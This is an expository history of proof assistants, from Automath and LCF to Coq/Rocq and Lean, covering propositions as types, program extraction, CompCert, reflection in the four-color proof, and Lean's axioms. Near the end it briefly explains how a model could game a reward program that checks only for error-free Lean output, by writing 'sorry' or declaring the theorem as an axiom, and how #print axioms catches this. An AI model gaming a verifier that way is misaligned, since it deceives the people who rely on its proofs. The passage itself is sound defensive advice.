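The 1975 run was not conclusive, because the checking program turned out to have two shortcomings. A new program, written by I. Zandleven and A. Kornaat, checked the whole book again in April 1977. It prevented clashes between variable names, a known danger. Carelessly substituting `y` for `x` in `fun y => x + y`, for example, gives `fun y => y + y`, which is a different function. De Bruijn avoided such clashes by replacing each variable name with a number that identifies the variable's own `fun` by counting outwards through the enclosing `fun`s, so no names are left to clash.

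The second check was possible because the proofs still existed as text. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk require that a small program be able to check a system's proofs independently, and they call this the de Bruijn criterion. A proof may fill several megabytes, but the program only has to confirm that each step follows one of a few rules, so a mathematician can read the program instead of the proof. Someone who distrusts the program can write another. The 1977 recheck met this standard only in part, because Zandleven had written both programs.

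Definitional equality makes it harder to keep the checker small. In principle a checker can simplify both expressions completely and compare the results, but de Bruijn found that this could take a prohibitive amount of work even in short books. The checker therefore tried shortcuts, such as first comparing `p` with `q` when it had to compare `f p` with `f q`. If `p` and `q` differed, `f p` and `f q` could still be equal, because `f` might ignore its argument, so the checker had to determine whether to unfold `f`. In conversational mode, the operator decided. When a check took a great deal of work, the writer had usually made a mistake.

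### Why Automath separated propositions from types

Early on, the Automath group used a single symbol, `type`, for propositions as well as for ordinary types such as the natural numbers. This caused trouble when they added classical logic, which includes the law of double negation: from "not not A", conclude A. Since "not A" is the type of functions from A to the empty type, the law is a term, here called `dn`:

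```
dn : ((A → Empty) → Empty) → A        for every type A
```

If A is a proposition, this is the familiar law, but A can also be an ordinary type. A function from `Nat` to `Empty` would show that there are no natural numbers, so a term of type `(Nat → Empty) → Empty` shows that there are some. Given this term, `dn` produces a number. In general, `dn` takes a proof that a type is not empty and returns an element of the type, even if the proof contains no method for finding one. For example, at least one digit must occur infinitely often in the decimal expansion of π, because the expansion never ends. Nobody knows which digits do, yet `dn` would return one.

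A function like `dn` is a choice operator. It implies a form of the axiom of choice, which allows mathematicians to pick an element from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule. Many mathematicians accept that axiom, but it is a separate assumption, and the Automath group did not want it to follow from double negation. They introduced a second symbol, `prop`, which obeyed the same rules as `type`, and stated the law of double negation for `prop` only. Van Benthem Jutting considered the distinction essential for classical logic, but he thought the version with only `type` was still valuable for constructive logic.

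Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, finds another reason for the split more compelling. His 2023 blog post *Propositions as types: explained (and debunked)* takes it from de Bruijn's survey. Only positive numbers have a logarithm, so in Automath the function `log` takes a number and a proof that the number is positive. The logarithm of 3 has to be written `log(3, p)`, where `p` proves that 3 > 0. Someone else may have a different proof `q`, perhaps from noticing that 3 is the square of a nonzero number. Then `log(3, p)` and `log(3, q)` are different expressions, and the user has to prove that they are equal, which no ordinary mathematician would think of doing.

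De Bruijn's solution was proof irrelevance, the rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are definitionally equal. The checker then accepts `log(3, p)` in place of `log(3, q)` without a proof that they are equal. The rule, which Lean also uses today, requires `prop` to be separate from `type`, because applying it to ordinary types would make all numbers equal. Van Benthem Jutting left it out of the Landau translation, partly because the first three chapters rarely use functions like `log`, and later regretted this.

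A system with proof irrelevance must stop programs from computing data from the label, `left` or `right`, on a proof of "A or B". Otherwise a program could return 0 for `left a` and 1 for `right b`. If A and B are both true, these two proofs are equal by proof irrelevance, so 0 would equal 1. Paulson concludes that the intuitionists' scheme "falls apart", and he is right about "or" and "there exists", since their proofs no longer carry usable information. Less changes for implication and "for all", whose proofs are still functions that one applies to get further proofs.

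### LCF and the protected type of theorems

Milner's first LCF stored each proof as a data structure and ran short of memory. The computer at Stanford, which dozens of researchers shared, could address little more than one megabyte, according to Paulson's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022). The Automath group had memory problems too, since its translation of Landau took up about 6.5 megabytes in coded form. When the group checked the later chapters, it temporarily replaced the proofs in earlier ones with axioms that stated the same theorems, then restored the proofs for the final run. Edinburgh LCF, which Milner began around 1973, discarded proofs permanently and kept only the theorems. Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, compares the system to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof to make room for the later ones.

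If the proof is gone, something else has to guarantee that the theorem had one. Milner and his colleagues designed a programming language, ML, in which a programmer can declare a protected data type, one whose values only a fixed set of functions can create. In LCF that type is called `thm`, for theorem, and the functions are the inference rules. For modus ponens there is a function `mp`, which takes two theorems and returns a third. In the following lines the sign ⊢ marks a value of type `thm`:

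```
mp (⊢ p ⇒ q) (⊢ p)   →   ⊢ q
mp (⊢ p ⇒ q) (⊢ q)   →   error
```

Users can write any program to search for proofs, but the program can make a `thm` only by calling `mp` or one of the other rules, because ML's type checker rejects every other way of making one. The part of the system that defines `thm` is its kernel, and only an error there or in ML itself can produce a false theorem.

The search programs are mostly tactics, another of Milner's inventions. A tactic takes a goal and returns smaller goals, along with a function that is meant to turn theorems for the smaller goals into a theorem for the original one. For the goal "B and A", a tactic might return the goals B and A and the rule that joins two theorems with "and". A tactic's author can get this wrong, which wastes the user's time but can't create a false theorem, because the function has to go through the kernel.

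LCF relies on types as heavily as Automath does, but uses them differently. In Automath, each proposition is a type of its own. In LCF, every theorem has the type `thm`, whatever it states, much as every proposition in Church's 1940 system has the type o. The function `mp`, rather than ML's type checker, compares p with the left side of p ⇒ q, and it does so when it runs. An LCF system therefore checks a proof by executing a program, while Automath checks a term without needing to execute it. Paulson writes that LCF's protected type has "absolutely nothing to do with" propositions as types. The results of LCF's checks could still serve as a reward.

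Gordon, who had worked on Edinburgh LCF, adapted its code in the 1980s to verify computer hardware. The result was HOL, named after higher-order logic, a classical logic that can quantify over functions and sets. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019), in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, list HOL4, HOL Light and ProofPower as later versions of HOL, and Isabelle as another descendant of LCF.

A small kernel can still be wrong. Gordon recalls that HOL's first rules for making definitions seemed obviously correct until two users independently found that the rules could make the logic inconsistent. The rules allowed a definition such as "c means that the type α has exactly one element", where α stands for any type. Here c is true if α is a one-element type and false if α is the natural numbers, so c is both true and false. The developers added conditions to exclude such definitions, and Andrew Pitts proved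 on paper that the corrected rules were safe.

### From Martin-Löf to Coq

Automath had no built-in numbers, so users added them and the principle of induction as axioms. An axiom has no simplification step, so if Howard's induction term R is only an axiom, a checker can't evaluate `R 3 b s`. Martin-Löf's type theory, which he developed from 1971, includes the natural numbers and their recursion rule. A checker can therefore evaluate such terms, and 1 + 1 is definitionally equal to 2. The theory also has the stronger dependent pairs that Howard had left for later. Its first version had a type of all types, which included itself, and the French logician Jean-Yves Girard showed that this leads to a contradiction. Later versions arrange types in levels so that no type contains itself.

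In the mid-1980s Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet, working in France, combined dependent types with something that neither Automath's main languages nor Martin-Löf's theory allowed, namely functions that take any proposition as an argument. In their Calculus of Constructions, the logical words need no rules of their own. For example, one can define:

```
A and B   :=   for all propositions C, (A → (B → C)) → C
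```

This defines "A and B" as the claim that whatever follows from A and B together is true. If `p` is a proof of "A and B", then `p A (fun a => fun b => a)` is a proof of A. It applies `p` to A, as the choice of C, and to the function that returns its first argument. The definition is circular in a way, because C ranges over all propositions, including "A and B" itself, and Martin-Löf avoided such definitions for that reason.

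The calculus cannot prove induction for numbers defined in the same style. Around the end of the 1980s, Coquand and Christine Paulin-Mohring extended it with inductive types. To define one, the user lists the ways to build a value, such as zero and successor for the natural numbers, and the system supplies the matching recursion and induction rules.

The proof assistant Coq, first released in 1989 and now called Rocq, descends from both Automath and LCF. Geuvers and Nederpelt trace it to Automath, whose ideas inspired Coquand and Huet. Paulson and colleagues list it among the descendants of LCF, and according to Paulson's *Memories* (2022), Huet used a later version of LCF for his early experiments. Coq's users write tactics, as in LCF, but the tactics build a proof term, which the kernel checks by finding its type, as in Automath.

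### How far Paulson's objection goes

In a 2023 post, Paulson disputes the beliefs that most modern proof assistants rest on propositions as types and that any computer implementation of logic needs the principle. The systems that descend from LCF show that the principle isn't necessary. They can also handle hard mathematics. Isabelle, for example, played a critical part in verifying Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres.

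He also writes that the principle proved "unworkable" in the earliest days of Automath, and that all the main proof assistants now keep propositions and types apart. This is true of the strict version, in which every type is also a proposition. The Automath group stopped applying exactly the same rules to numbers and proofs, but Automath still stored a proof as a term whose type was the proposition, and the Landau translation consists of such terms. Rocq and Lean also store proofs this way, with propositions as a special kind of type.

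Paulson also objects to the treatment of equality. If x = y, a proof of P(x) ought to count as a proof of P(y), but a checker that relies on definitional equality accepts the proof only if it can compute that x and y are the same. For example, a list of length m + n doesn't automatically have the type "list of length n + m". This is a nuisance, but Paulson overstates it when he writes that one can no longer infer P(y). Rocq and Lean both allow the inference if the user supplies an explicit proof that x = y.

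Treating propositions as types lets one type checker handle both calculations and proofs, because the rule that applies a function to a number also applies a theorem to a number. It also lets functions such as `log` require a proof as an argument. HOL needs inference rules in addition to its type checker, but its logic is simpler, and its checker doesn't have to run programs inside types to decide whether two types are equal.

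A stored proof is also data that other programs can use. The Automath group had a program that could take any line of the Landau book and extract the smallest correct book containing it, including every definition and theorem the line depended on. Barendregt and Wiedijk mention another use, extracting executable programs from proofs. An independent checker also needs a record of the proof, but an LCF system could supply one by writing down each inference as it performs it. A system like Rocq produces the record by design, because its kernel checks only such records. People still dispute whether these records have made proof assistants any safer, and Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, calls them "dead weight".

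## What it means to run a proof, 1980 to 2008

If a stored proof is a program, running it can mean four different things. The first is simplifying the proof term to remove its detours, as Prawitz and Howard described. The second is extracting a separate program from the proof and running it outside the proof assistant. The third is proof by computation, in which the term refers to an ordinary program and the checker executes that program while comparing types. The fourth is having the proof assistant run the script of tactics that builds the term. Only the last two affect whether the assistant accepts a proof.

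### Extracting a program from a proof

Under the BHK reading, a proof that every input has a suitable output contains a method for finding the output. Coquand and Huet (1988), in *The Calculus of Constructions*, point out that removing the types from a proof term leaves a plain lambda expression, which is the proof's algorithm. This program still computes with proofs as well as data. Letouzey (2004), in *Certified functional programming*, considers theorems of the form "for every x with P(x), there exists a y with Q(x, y)". The proof of such a theorem takes x and a proof of P(x), and returns y and a proof of Q(x, y). A programmer wants a function that takes x and returns y, so extraction has to delete the proofs.

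Take the theorem that every natural number is even or odd:

```
for all n, (there exists a k with n = 2k) or (there exists a k with n = 2k + 1)
```

The proof is by induction. Zero is even, with k = 0. If n = 2k, then n + 1 = 2k + 1, so n + 1 is odd with the same k. If n = 2k + 1, then n + 1 = 2(k + 1), so n + 1 is even and k goes up by one. As a recursive function, the proof looks like this:

```
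parity 0        =  left (0, e0)
parity (n + 1)  =  right (k, e1)       if parity n = left (k, p)
                   left (k + 1, e2)    if parity n = right (k, p)
```

Here `p` is the proof of the equation for n, and `e0`, `e1` and `e2` are proofs of the three equations that the argument needs. Extraction erases all four and keeps the numbers and the labels:

```
parity 0        =  left 0
parity (n + 1)  =  right k        if parity n = left k
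                   left (k + 1)   if parity n = right k
```

For the inputs 0 to 5, this program returns `left 0`, `right 0`, `left 1`, `right 1`, `left 2` and `right 2`. The last answer means that 5 is odd and equals 2 · 2 + 1. Although the theorem is only about even and odd numbers, running its proof also divides the input by 2.

Christine Paulin-Mohring's method, published in *Extracting Fω's Programs from Proofs in the Calculus of Constructions* (1989), lets the user decide what counts as a proof and what counts as data. Coq has versions of "or" and "there exists" in both `Prop`, the type of purely logical propositions, and `Set`, the type of data. Extraction deletes proofs of the `Prop` versions and keeps the labels and numbers from the `Set` versions. In the example, the equations are in `Prop` and everything else is in `Set`. If the user moves "there exists" to `Prop` as well, k disappears,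 and the program returns only a label that switches at every step. If "or" moves too, nothing useful remains. Extraction can delete proofs in `Prop` because Coq's typing rules stop data from depending on their content.

To show that the remaining program is correct, Paulin-Mohring adapted realizability, which the logician Stephen Kleene introduced in 1945. A program realizes the theorem about P and Q if it returns a y with Q(x, y) for every x with P(x), even if it supplies no evidence that Q(x, y) holds. Paulin-Mohring proved that extraction always yields a program that realizes the original proposition.

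Her proof covered programs in Fω, a typed lambda calculus in which every program halts. Users also wanted axioms that have no counterpart in Fω, and by Letouzey's account, some of the resulting programs crashed or ran forever. Division shows what can go wrong. Letouzey, in *Extraction in Coq*, proves that for all x and all y ≠ 0 there is a z with z · y ≤ x < (z + 1) · y, and extracts the usual method of repeated subtraction:

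```
div x y  =  if y ≤ x then div (x - y) y + 1 else 0
```

In Coq, `div` takes a third argument, a proof that the divisor is not 0. The expression `div 0 0` is therefore a harmless function that can't run without a proof of 0 ≠ 0, which nobody can supply. If extraction deletes the third argument, `div 0 0` runs immediately and subtracts 0 from 0 forever. Letouzey's redesigned extraction replaces the proof with a dummy argument in such cases, so `div 0 0` still can't run without a third argument.

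Different proofs of the same theorem give different programs, and a clear proof can give an inefficient program, so extraction works best when whoever writes the proof already has a program in mind. Letouzey also defines division by counting up from 0 to x and testing at each step whether the quotient should increase. To divide 1,000 by 100, this version makes 1,000 tests, while his other version makes 10 subtractions. A group at Nijmegen had a constructive proof of the fundamental theorem of algebra, that every non-constant polynomial has a complex root, so in principle they had a program for finding roots. According to Letouzey, every attempt to compute even approximate roots with it had failed.

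### The CompCert compiler

The best-known product of extraction is CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a mistake in it can introduce errors into correct software. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a version that compiles a large subset of C for PowerPC processors. Its main theorem states that if the source program never does anything undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, the compiled program behaves as the source program prescribes. The Coq development took about three person-years and has 42,000 lines. Of these, 14% define the compiler's algorithms, 10% define what programs in the various languages mean, and 76% are the proof of correctness, which extraction deletes. Code compiled by CompCert ran 12% slower on average than code from the standard compiler GCC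 at its second optimization level.

Leroy wrote the compiler's algorithms as ordinary functions in Coq's language and proved theorems about them separately, rather than extracting the compiler from a proof that every C program has an equivalent PowerPC program. Extraction then mostly translates these functions into OCaml, a language descended from ML. CompCert is therefore weaker evidence for proofs as programs than people sometimes suggest. It does show the value of a single language for programs and proofs, because Leroy could reason about the compiler's functions directly.

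The compiler assigns variables to the processor's few registers by coloring a graph. Leroy used unverified OCaml code to search for a coloring. A small function, which he wrote and proved correct in Coq, checks each coloring and stops the compilation if it finds a mistake. Like a tactic, the search doesn't need to be proved correct, because its output is checked.

Extraction happens after the proof checker has finished, so the checker can't catch mistakes in it. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) gives an example in which a Coq user declares a constant `size` with a proof that it is less than 10, and leaves OCaml to supply its value. Extraction deletes the proof, and nothing prevents the user from supplying 11. Theorems that rely on `size` being less than 10 then don't hold for the program that runs. CompCert avoids such declarations,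 but its users still have to trust the extraction tool and the OCaml compiler. Even so, the CompCert website reported in March 2026 that the compiler had been qualified for use with a flight computer for ATR 42 and 72 aircraft.

### Letting the checker do the calculation

Suppose we want to prove that 97 is prime. A direct proof has to rule out 95 possible divisors, from 2 to 96, and a direct proof for a larger prime would be longer still. It is easier to write a program `check` that takes a number n, tries every divisor from 2 to n − 1, and returns `true` if n is at least 2 and none of them divides it. We then prove once that the program can be trusted:

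```
check_valid : for all n, check n = true → n is prime
```

The proof that 97 is prime is now a single short term:

```
check_valid 97 (refl true)
```

The term `refl true` proves that `true = true`, since everything equals itself. But `check_valid 97` requires a proof of `check 97 = true`. To see whether the two types match, the checker runs `check 97`. The result is `true`, so the types match and the checker accepts the proof. With 91 in place of 97, `check 91` returns `false`, because 7 divides 91. The checker then compares `true = true` with `false = true` and reports a type error.

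The lemma guarantees only that a number is prime if `check` returns `true` for it. If `check` wrongly returned `false` for some primes, `check_valid` would still be true, and the only harm would be that this method couldn't prove those numbers prime. If `check` returned `true` for a composite number such as 91, nobody could have proved `check_valid`.

This method, called computational reflection, depends on definitional equality. In *Formal Proof—The Four-Color Theorem* (2008), the computer scientist Georges Gonthier recalls Henri Poincaré's remark that one doesn't prove 2 + 2 = 4 but checks it. Coq can check much longer calculations the same way, without recording them in the proof term. The work of checking the five-line proof with p, q and r grew with its length, but a one-line proof that uses reflection can take a computer an hour to check.

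### The four-color theorem

Gonthier used reflection to prove that four colors are enough to color any map in the plane so that no two neighboring regions have the same color. Francis Guthrie had posed the problem in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but no one noticed the mistake in it for ten years. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, but they relied on computer programs to work through about a billion cases. Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof in 1995 that also relied on programs. Rerunning such a program gives little reassurance, because a programming error produces the same wrong answer every time.

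Both proofs assume that some map needs five colors and consider the smallest such map. A configuration is a group of regions together with the ring of regions around it. A reducible configuration can't occur in a smallest counterexample, because one could color a smaller map and rearrange the colors to fit the original. Robertson and his colleagues listed 633 reducible configurations and showed that every smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them, so there is no counterexample.

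Showing that one configuration is reducible is simple but laborious. For a ring of 14 regions there are about 20 million cases, and 137 of the 633 configurations have rings of that size. Gonthier wrote a program, `check_reducible`, that tests any configuration, and proved the counterpart of `check_valid` for it. Each configuration then needs only two logical steps, applying the lemma and observing that `true = true`. Gonthier, *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, reports that Coq takes an hour to check one of these two-step proofs. Checking the whole proof took three days, whereas the programs of Robertson and his colleagues had needed only three hours a decade earlier.

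Most of the human work went into the geometry of maps, including facts that look obvious in a drawing. That part took a few years, while Gonthier finished the part on reducibility in a few months of part-time work. He had started in 2000 by proving part of the 1995 program correct, and then realized that he also had to check whether he had stated its correctness properly. To do that, he formalized the entire theorem in a proof of about 60,000 lines, which he completed in 2005.

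Gonthier credits propositions as types, dependent types and reflection for the project's success. A system such as HOL Light can also do calculations inside proofs, but it normally carries out each step by calling an inference rule, which is slower. With Coq's approach, however, one also has to trust the evaluator. The basic evaluator in Coq's kernel is slow, so Coq's developers added two faster ones. Monniaux and Boulmé report several critical bugs in them. One bug, involving types with more than 255 constructors (the basic ways to build a value), let users prove a false statement.

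### Running the script

Coq also runs the author's script of tactics, which builds the term. For the theorem that every number is even or odd, this script is enough:

```
induction n as [| n IH].
- left. exists 0. reflexivity.
- destruct IH as [[k p] | [k p]].
  + right. exists k. lia.
  + left. exists (k + 1). lia.
```

The `induction` tactic creates two goals, one for 0 and one for n + 1. In the second, `destruct` separates the case where n is even from the case where n is odd. The `exists` tactic supplies the number, and `lia` searches for proofs of facts about addition and inequalities. Together they build a term much like `parity`. This script runs once, while the author is writing the proof, and never calculates whether a particular number is even. The extracted program runs afterwards, whenever somebody wants to know whether a number is even.

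A script can fail for many reasons that have nothing to do with the theorem. A search may find nothing or take too long, and a new version of Coq may change how a tactic behaves. Gonthier extended Coq's command language so heavily that his scripts worked only in version 7.3.1. The kernel still checked the finished terms, so nobody has to trust his extensions. Because of this check, tactics can even call outside software, as Monniaux and Boulmé point out. Gonthier's scripts contain about 21,000 commands that compute, rewrite or split into cases, and 7,000 that take explicit logical steps. He thought many of the scripts looked more like testing and debugging scripts than mathematical arguments.

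### Classical proofs and provisional answers

All of this becomes harder when a proof uses the law of excluded middle. In Coq, one can add the law as an axiom, a constant that has a type but no definition:

```
em : for all A, A or not A
```

Let G be Goldbach's conjecture. The following program should return 0 if the conjecture is true and 1 if it is false:

```
cases (em G) (fun p => 0) (fun q => 1)
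```

It can't return either, because the simplification rules for `cases` apply only to `left` or `right`, and `em G` is neither. The axiom guarantees that one of the two has a proof but gives no value to compute with. Coq's type checker rejects the program if the "or" belongs to `Prop`, since the program would turn the content of a proof into data.

That restriction is also why classical reasoning causes few problems in practice. CompCert's proof assumes excluded middle, but the compiler still runs because extraction deletes the parts that use the axiom. Gonthier proved the combinatorial core of the four-color theorem without excluded middle and needed it only for the real numbers, which are used to describe maps in the plane. His program `check_reducible` computes either `true` or `false`, so he could reason by cases on its result without any axiom.

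In 1990, the computer scientist Tim Griffin found that classical proofs have computational content of their own, although for a long time they had seemed to have none. *Propositions as Types* describes his observation that Peirce's law, which has no intuitionistic proof, is the type of call/cc, a control operator in the programming language Scheme. A control operator lets a program jump to another point in its execution. The double-negation term `dn`, which caused trouble for the Automath group, is a close relative of call/cc and has the type `((A → Empty) → Empty) → A`.

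At any point while a program runs, the rest of the computation is called the continuation, and it needs some value to proceed. If it needs a value of type `A`, we can treat it as a function that takes an `A`. Calling this function jumps to the continuation and never returns, so its type can be `A → Empty`, or "not A". The operator `dn` captures the current continuation and passes it to its argument. When the argument calls the continuation with some value `a`, the program jumps back and continues as if `dn` had returned `a`.

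With this operator, excluded middle is no longer an axiom without a definition. It has a program:

```
dn (fun k => k (right (fun a => k (left a))))
```

Suppose A is the claim that Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample. When called for a proof of "A or not A", the program immediately returns `right`, meaning that there is no counterexample, without doing any number theory. As evidence it supplies the function `fun a => k (left a)`, which should turn any proof of A into a contradiction. The caller can test this answer only by applying the function to a proof `a` of A, which requires an actual counterexample. If the caller ever supplies one, the function calls `k`, which jumps back to the original call and this time returns `left a`, using the caller's counterexample as the proof of A.

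The program never reaches a contradiction, but it doesn't settle Goldbach's conjecture either. A "left" or "right" from a classical proof may be provisional, unlike the labels that `parity` returns. Chet Murthy then connected Griffin's discovery to older work by Kolmogorov and Gödel, who had shown how to translate classical proofs into intuitionistic ones by inserting double negations. Murthy noticed that this translation corresponds to a transformation that compilers use to make continuations explicit. Miquel's *Classical program extraction in the calculus of constructions* later extended extraction to classical proofs in a calculus related to Coq's.

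Coq performs none of these jumps when it checks a classical proof. The kernel only looks up the type of `em` and confirms that it fits. It treats `parity` the same way. If the last line mistakenly had `left k` instead of `left (k + 1)`, tests on the inputs 0 and 1 would miss the error. The type checker would reject the definition, because the line would require a proof that n + 1 = 2k, and the available proof shows only that n = 2k + 1. The checker executes code only as far as it must to compare two types, as with `check 97`.

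## What Lean checks and what it executes, 2013 to 2026

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and Lean's manual dates the first official release to June 2014. Like Coq, Lean has tactics that build proof terms, and its logic is a version of the Calculus of Constructions. The current version, Lean 4, is also a general-purpose programming language, and its developers wrote most of the system, including the tactics, in Lean itself. Lean therefore executes a lot of code when it processes a file of proofs, but very little of that code decides whether a proof is correct.

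### One theorem from script to verdict

Take the theorem that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. The left column shows what an author types, and the right column shows, slightly simplified, the proof term that Lean builds from it:

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) :        fun n =>
    0 + n = n := by
  induction n with                     Nat.rec (motive := fun m => 0 + m = m)
  | zero => rfl                          rfl
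  | succ k ih =>                         (fun k ih =>
      exact congrArg Nat.succ ih           congrArg Nat.succ ih)

n
```

The Lean manual's chapter *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the stages in between. A parser turns the characters into a tree, and the elaborator translates the tree into Lean's core language, which is much simpler and leaves nothing implicit. For example, the theorem as written doesn't specify what kind of zero or addition it uses, so the elaborator infers from `n : Nat` that both belong to the natural numbers.

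The elaborator runs the tactics that follow `by`. The `induction` tactic is a Lean program that takes the goal 0 + n = n and returns an unfinished term with two gaps, one for 0 and one for the step from k to k + 1. `Nat.rec` is Lean's version of Howard's induction term R, and `motive` is the property that the induction is meant to prove. The `rfl` tactic fills the first gap with a proof that something equals itself. The second gap comes with an assumption `ih`, a proof that 0 + k = k. The term `congrArg Nat.succ ih` applies the successor function to both sides of that equation, and `exact` puts the term in the gap.

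The kernel receives the finished term and the statement, but not the tactic script. It computes the term's type and compares it with the statement. If they match, Lean stores the theorem for later use; otherwise, it reports an error. An author can also skip the tactics and write a term like the one on the right, which the kernel checks in the same way.

As in Coq, the kernel's check protects users from faulty tactics, but not from errors in the statement being proved. If the elaborator misinterprets the statement, or if the statement relies on a wrong definition, the kernel checks a proof of something the author didn't mean. According to a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, the public record of Lean's user forum, how Lean elaborates a proof doesn't matter, but users have to be sure of the definitions and the statement.

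### What the kernel computes

Lean defines addition by the two rules behind the earlier proof that 1 + 1 = 2, namely a + 0 = a and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Both rules depend on the form of the second number only. As a result, Lean treats two very similar lines differently:

```
example (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl     -- accepted
example (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := rfl     -- rejected
```

The term `rfl` proves only that something equals itself, such as n = n. In the first line, the kernel compares n = n with n + 0 = n. The first rule for addition turns n + 0 into n, whatever n is, so the two types are definitionally equal and the kernel accepts the proof. In the second line, neither rule applies to 0 + n, because n is a variable rather than an explicit 0 or successor. The kernel would accept `rfl` for 0 + 5 = 5, since it can calculate 0 + 5, but the general statement needs induction.

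The difference comes entirely from how Lean defines addition. If Lean's developers had defined it by recursion on the first number, `rfl` would prove 0 + n = n, and n + 0 = n would need induction.

The induction proof also relies on the kernel's calculations. In the step from k to k + 1, `congrArg Nat.succ ih` proves one equation, and the gap requires another:

```
proved:     S(0 + k) = S(k)
required:   0 + S(k) = S(k)
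```

The second rule for addition turns 0 + S(k) into S(0 + k), so the kernel accepts the term without any further proof.

*Lean4Lean*, Carneiro's paper about a second version of the kernel that he wrote in Lean itself, explains how the kernel keeps such calculations short. The kernel simplifies an expression only until the outermost part has its final form, and goes further only if the comparison requires it. It also stores large numbers compactly and has fast built-in routines for operations such as multiplication, since writing a million as S(S(S(…))) would be impractical. Users have to trust these routines along with the rest of the kernel.

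### Prop, universes and inductive types

Lean sorts types into universes, which are types whose members are themselves types. The `#check` command shows where an expression belongs:

```
#check 2 + 2 = 5               -- Prop
#check ∀ n : Nat, n + 0 = n    -- Prop
#check Nat                     -- Type
#check Type                    -- Type 1
```

`Prop` is the universe of propositions, including false ones, and `Type` is the universe of ordinary data types. `Type` itself belongs to `Type 1`, `Type 1` belongs to `Type 2`, and so on. This hierarchy avoids the contradiction that Girard found in Martin-Löf's type of all types.

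The second line depends on an exception to Lean's usual rule, which puts a function type in the larger of the universes of its input and output. A proof of "for all n, n + 0 = n" is a function that takes a number, and `Nat` belongs to `Type`, so the usual rule would put this statement in `Type`. But when a function returns a proof of a proposition, Lean treats the function's type as a proposition too, no matter how large the input type is. A proposition can therefore make a claim about all propositions, including itself, as in the Calculus of Constructions.

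Lean has inductive types, as Coq does. Its library defines the natural numbers like this:

```
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ (n : Nat) : Nat
```

Lean generates `Nat.rec` from this definition. The library defines "and", "or", "there exists" and equality in the same way, so they need no rules of their own in the kernel. But the kernel must check each new inductive type, because a careless one could make the logic inconsistent. Carneiro's talk *Lean4Lean* (2024) gives the example of a type T whose values each contain a function from T to a two-element type. T would have a different value for every such function, but by Cantor's theorem there are always more of these functions than values of T. The kernel rejects the definition because T appears to the left of an arrow in the type of its own constructor's argument.

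Lean also has proof irrelevance, so `rfl` can show that any two proofs of a proposition are equal:

```
example (p : Prop) (h₁ h₂ : p) : h₁ = h₂ := rfl
```

As in de Bruijn's system, programs must not extract data from a proof, such as the number from a proof that a number with some property exists, and Lean's type checker rejects programs that do. It makes an exception for propositions whose definition allows at most one proof, such as equations. This exception lets a program use a proof that m = n to convert a list of length m into a list of length n, but it also causes most of the theoretical problems described below.

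### Axioms, `sorry` and `#print axioms`

Mathematicians who use Lean normally rely on three axioms, which Lean's *Axioms*, another chapter of the manual, lists with their types. In simplified form, they are:

```
propext           :  (a ↔ b) → a = b
Quot.sound        :  r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
Classical.choice  :  Nonempty α → α
```

`propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` applies to quotients, which are types that treat related values as the same. For example, if `r` relates hours that share a position on a 12-hour clock, it relates 1 and 13, so the axiom makes `Quot.mk r 1` and `Quot.mk r 13` equal. Lean's library uses quotients to prove that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input.

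`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has an element and returns an element. The Automath group introduced `prop` to prevent double negation from yielding such an operator. Lean's developers adopted it as an explicit axiom, and the library derives the law of excluded middle from the three axioms. Like `em` in Coq, `Classical.choice` has no simplification rule, and Lean's textbook calls it "entirely antithetical to a computational interpretation".

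Authors can declare further axioms of any type, true or false, and Lean has no way of checking whether they are consistent. Lean itself uses one called `sorryAx`, which proves anything. It stands behind `sorry`, the placeholder that authors write when they haven't finished a proof:

```
theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem worse : 2 + 2 = 5 ∧ 1 = 1 := ⟨wrong, rfl⟩
#print axioms worse      -- depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
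```

Lean shows a warning for the first theorem. It shows none for the second, because the proof of `worse` contains no `sorry` and only cites an earlier theorem. The editor even displays the blue check marks that normally mean that the kernel has accepted a complete proof. The third line reveals the problem. The command `#print axioms` follows every theorem and definition that a proof depends on, directly or indirectly, and lists the axioms it finds. Here are some typical results:

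| Theorem or definition | Axioms |
|---|---|
| the function that takes n to 1 + n + 2 | none |
| `(P ∨ False) = P` | `propext` |
| `P ∨ ¬P` | `propext`, `Quot.sound`, `Classical.choice` |
| any theorem that depends on an unfinished proof | `sorryAx`, possibly with others |

Lean's kernel checks that a term proves a statement, assuming the axioms hold. If a reward program only confirmed that Lean reports no errors, a model could get a reward of 1 by writing `sorry` or by declaring the desired theorem as an axiom. The program also has to check that the proof uses no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

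### `decide` and native evaluation

Lean's `decide` tactic uses the same method as Gonthier's proof of the four-color theorem:

```
example : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide
```

For many kinds of proposition, Lean's library has a program that returns either a proof or a refutation. The `decide` tactic runs this program and, if the answer is a proof, builds a short term like `check_valid 97 (refl true)`. The kernel then repeats the calculation when it compares types. If the program depends on excluded middle, the calculation stops at `Classical.choice` and the tactic fails, just as the program with `em G` couldn't return 0 or 1.

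Long calculations are a problem because the kernel is slow at them. Carneiro (2025), in *Lean4Lean*, a short summary of his project, notes that this makes proof by computation less practical in Lean than in Rocq. Lean therefore has a faster option, `native_decide`, which compiles the program and runs the compiled code:

```
theorem bigSum : (List.range 1001).sum = 500500 := by native_decide
```

The theorem `bigSum` states that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. The kernel does not repeat the addition, so anyone who relies on `bigSum` has to trust both the kernel and the far larger compiler. They also have to trust every library annotation that tells the compiler to replace a Lean function with other code, which may be written in C. If a replacement returned a different answer from the original function, somebody could use `native_decide` to prove a false statement.

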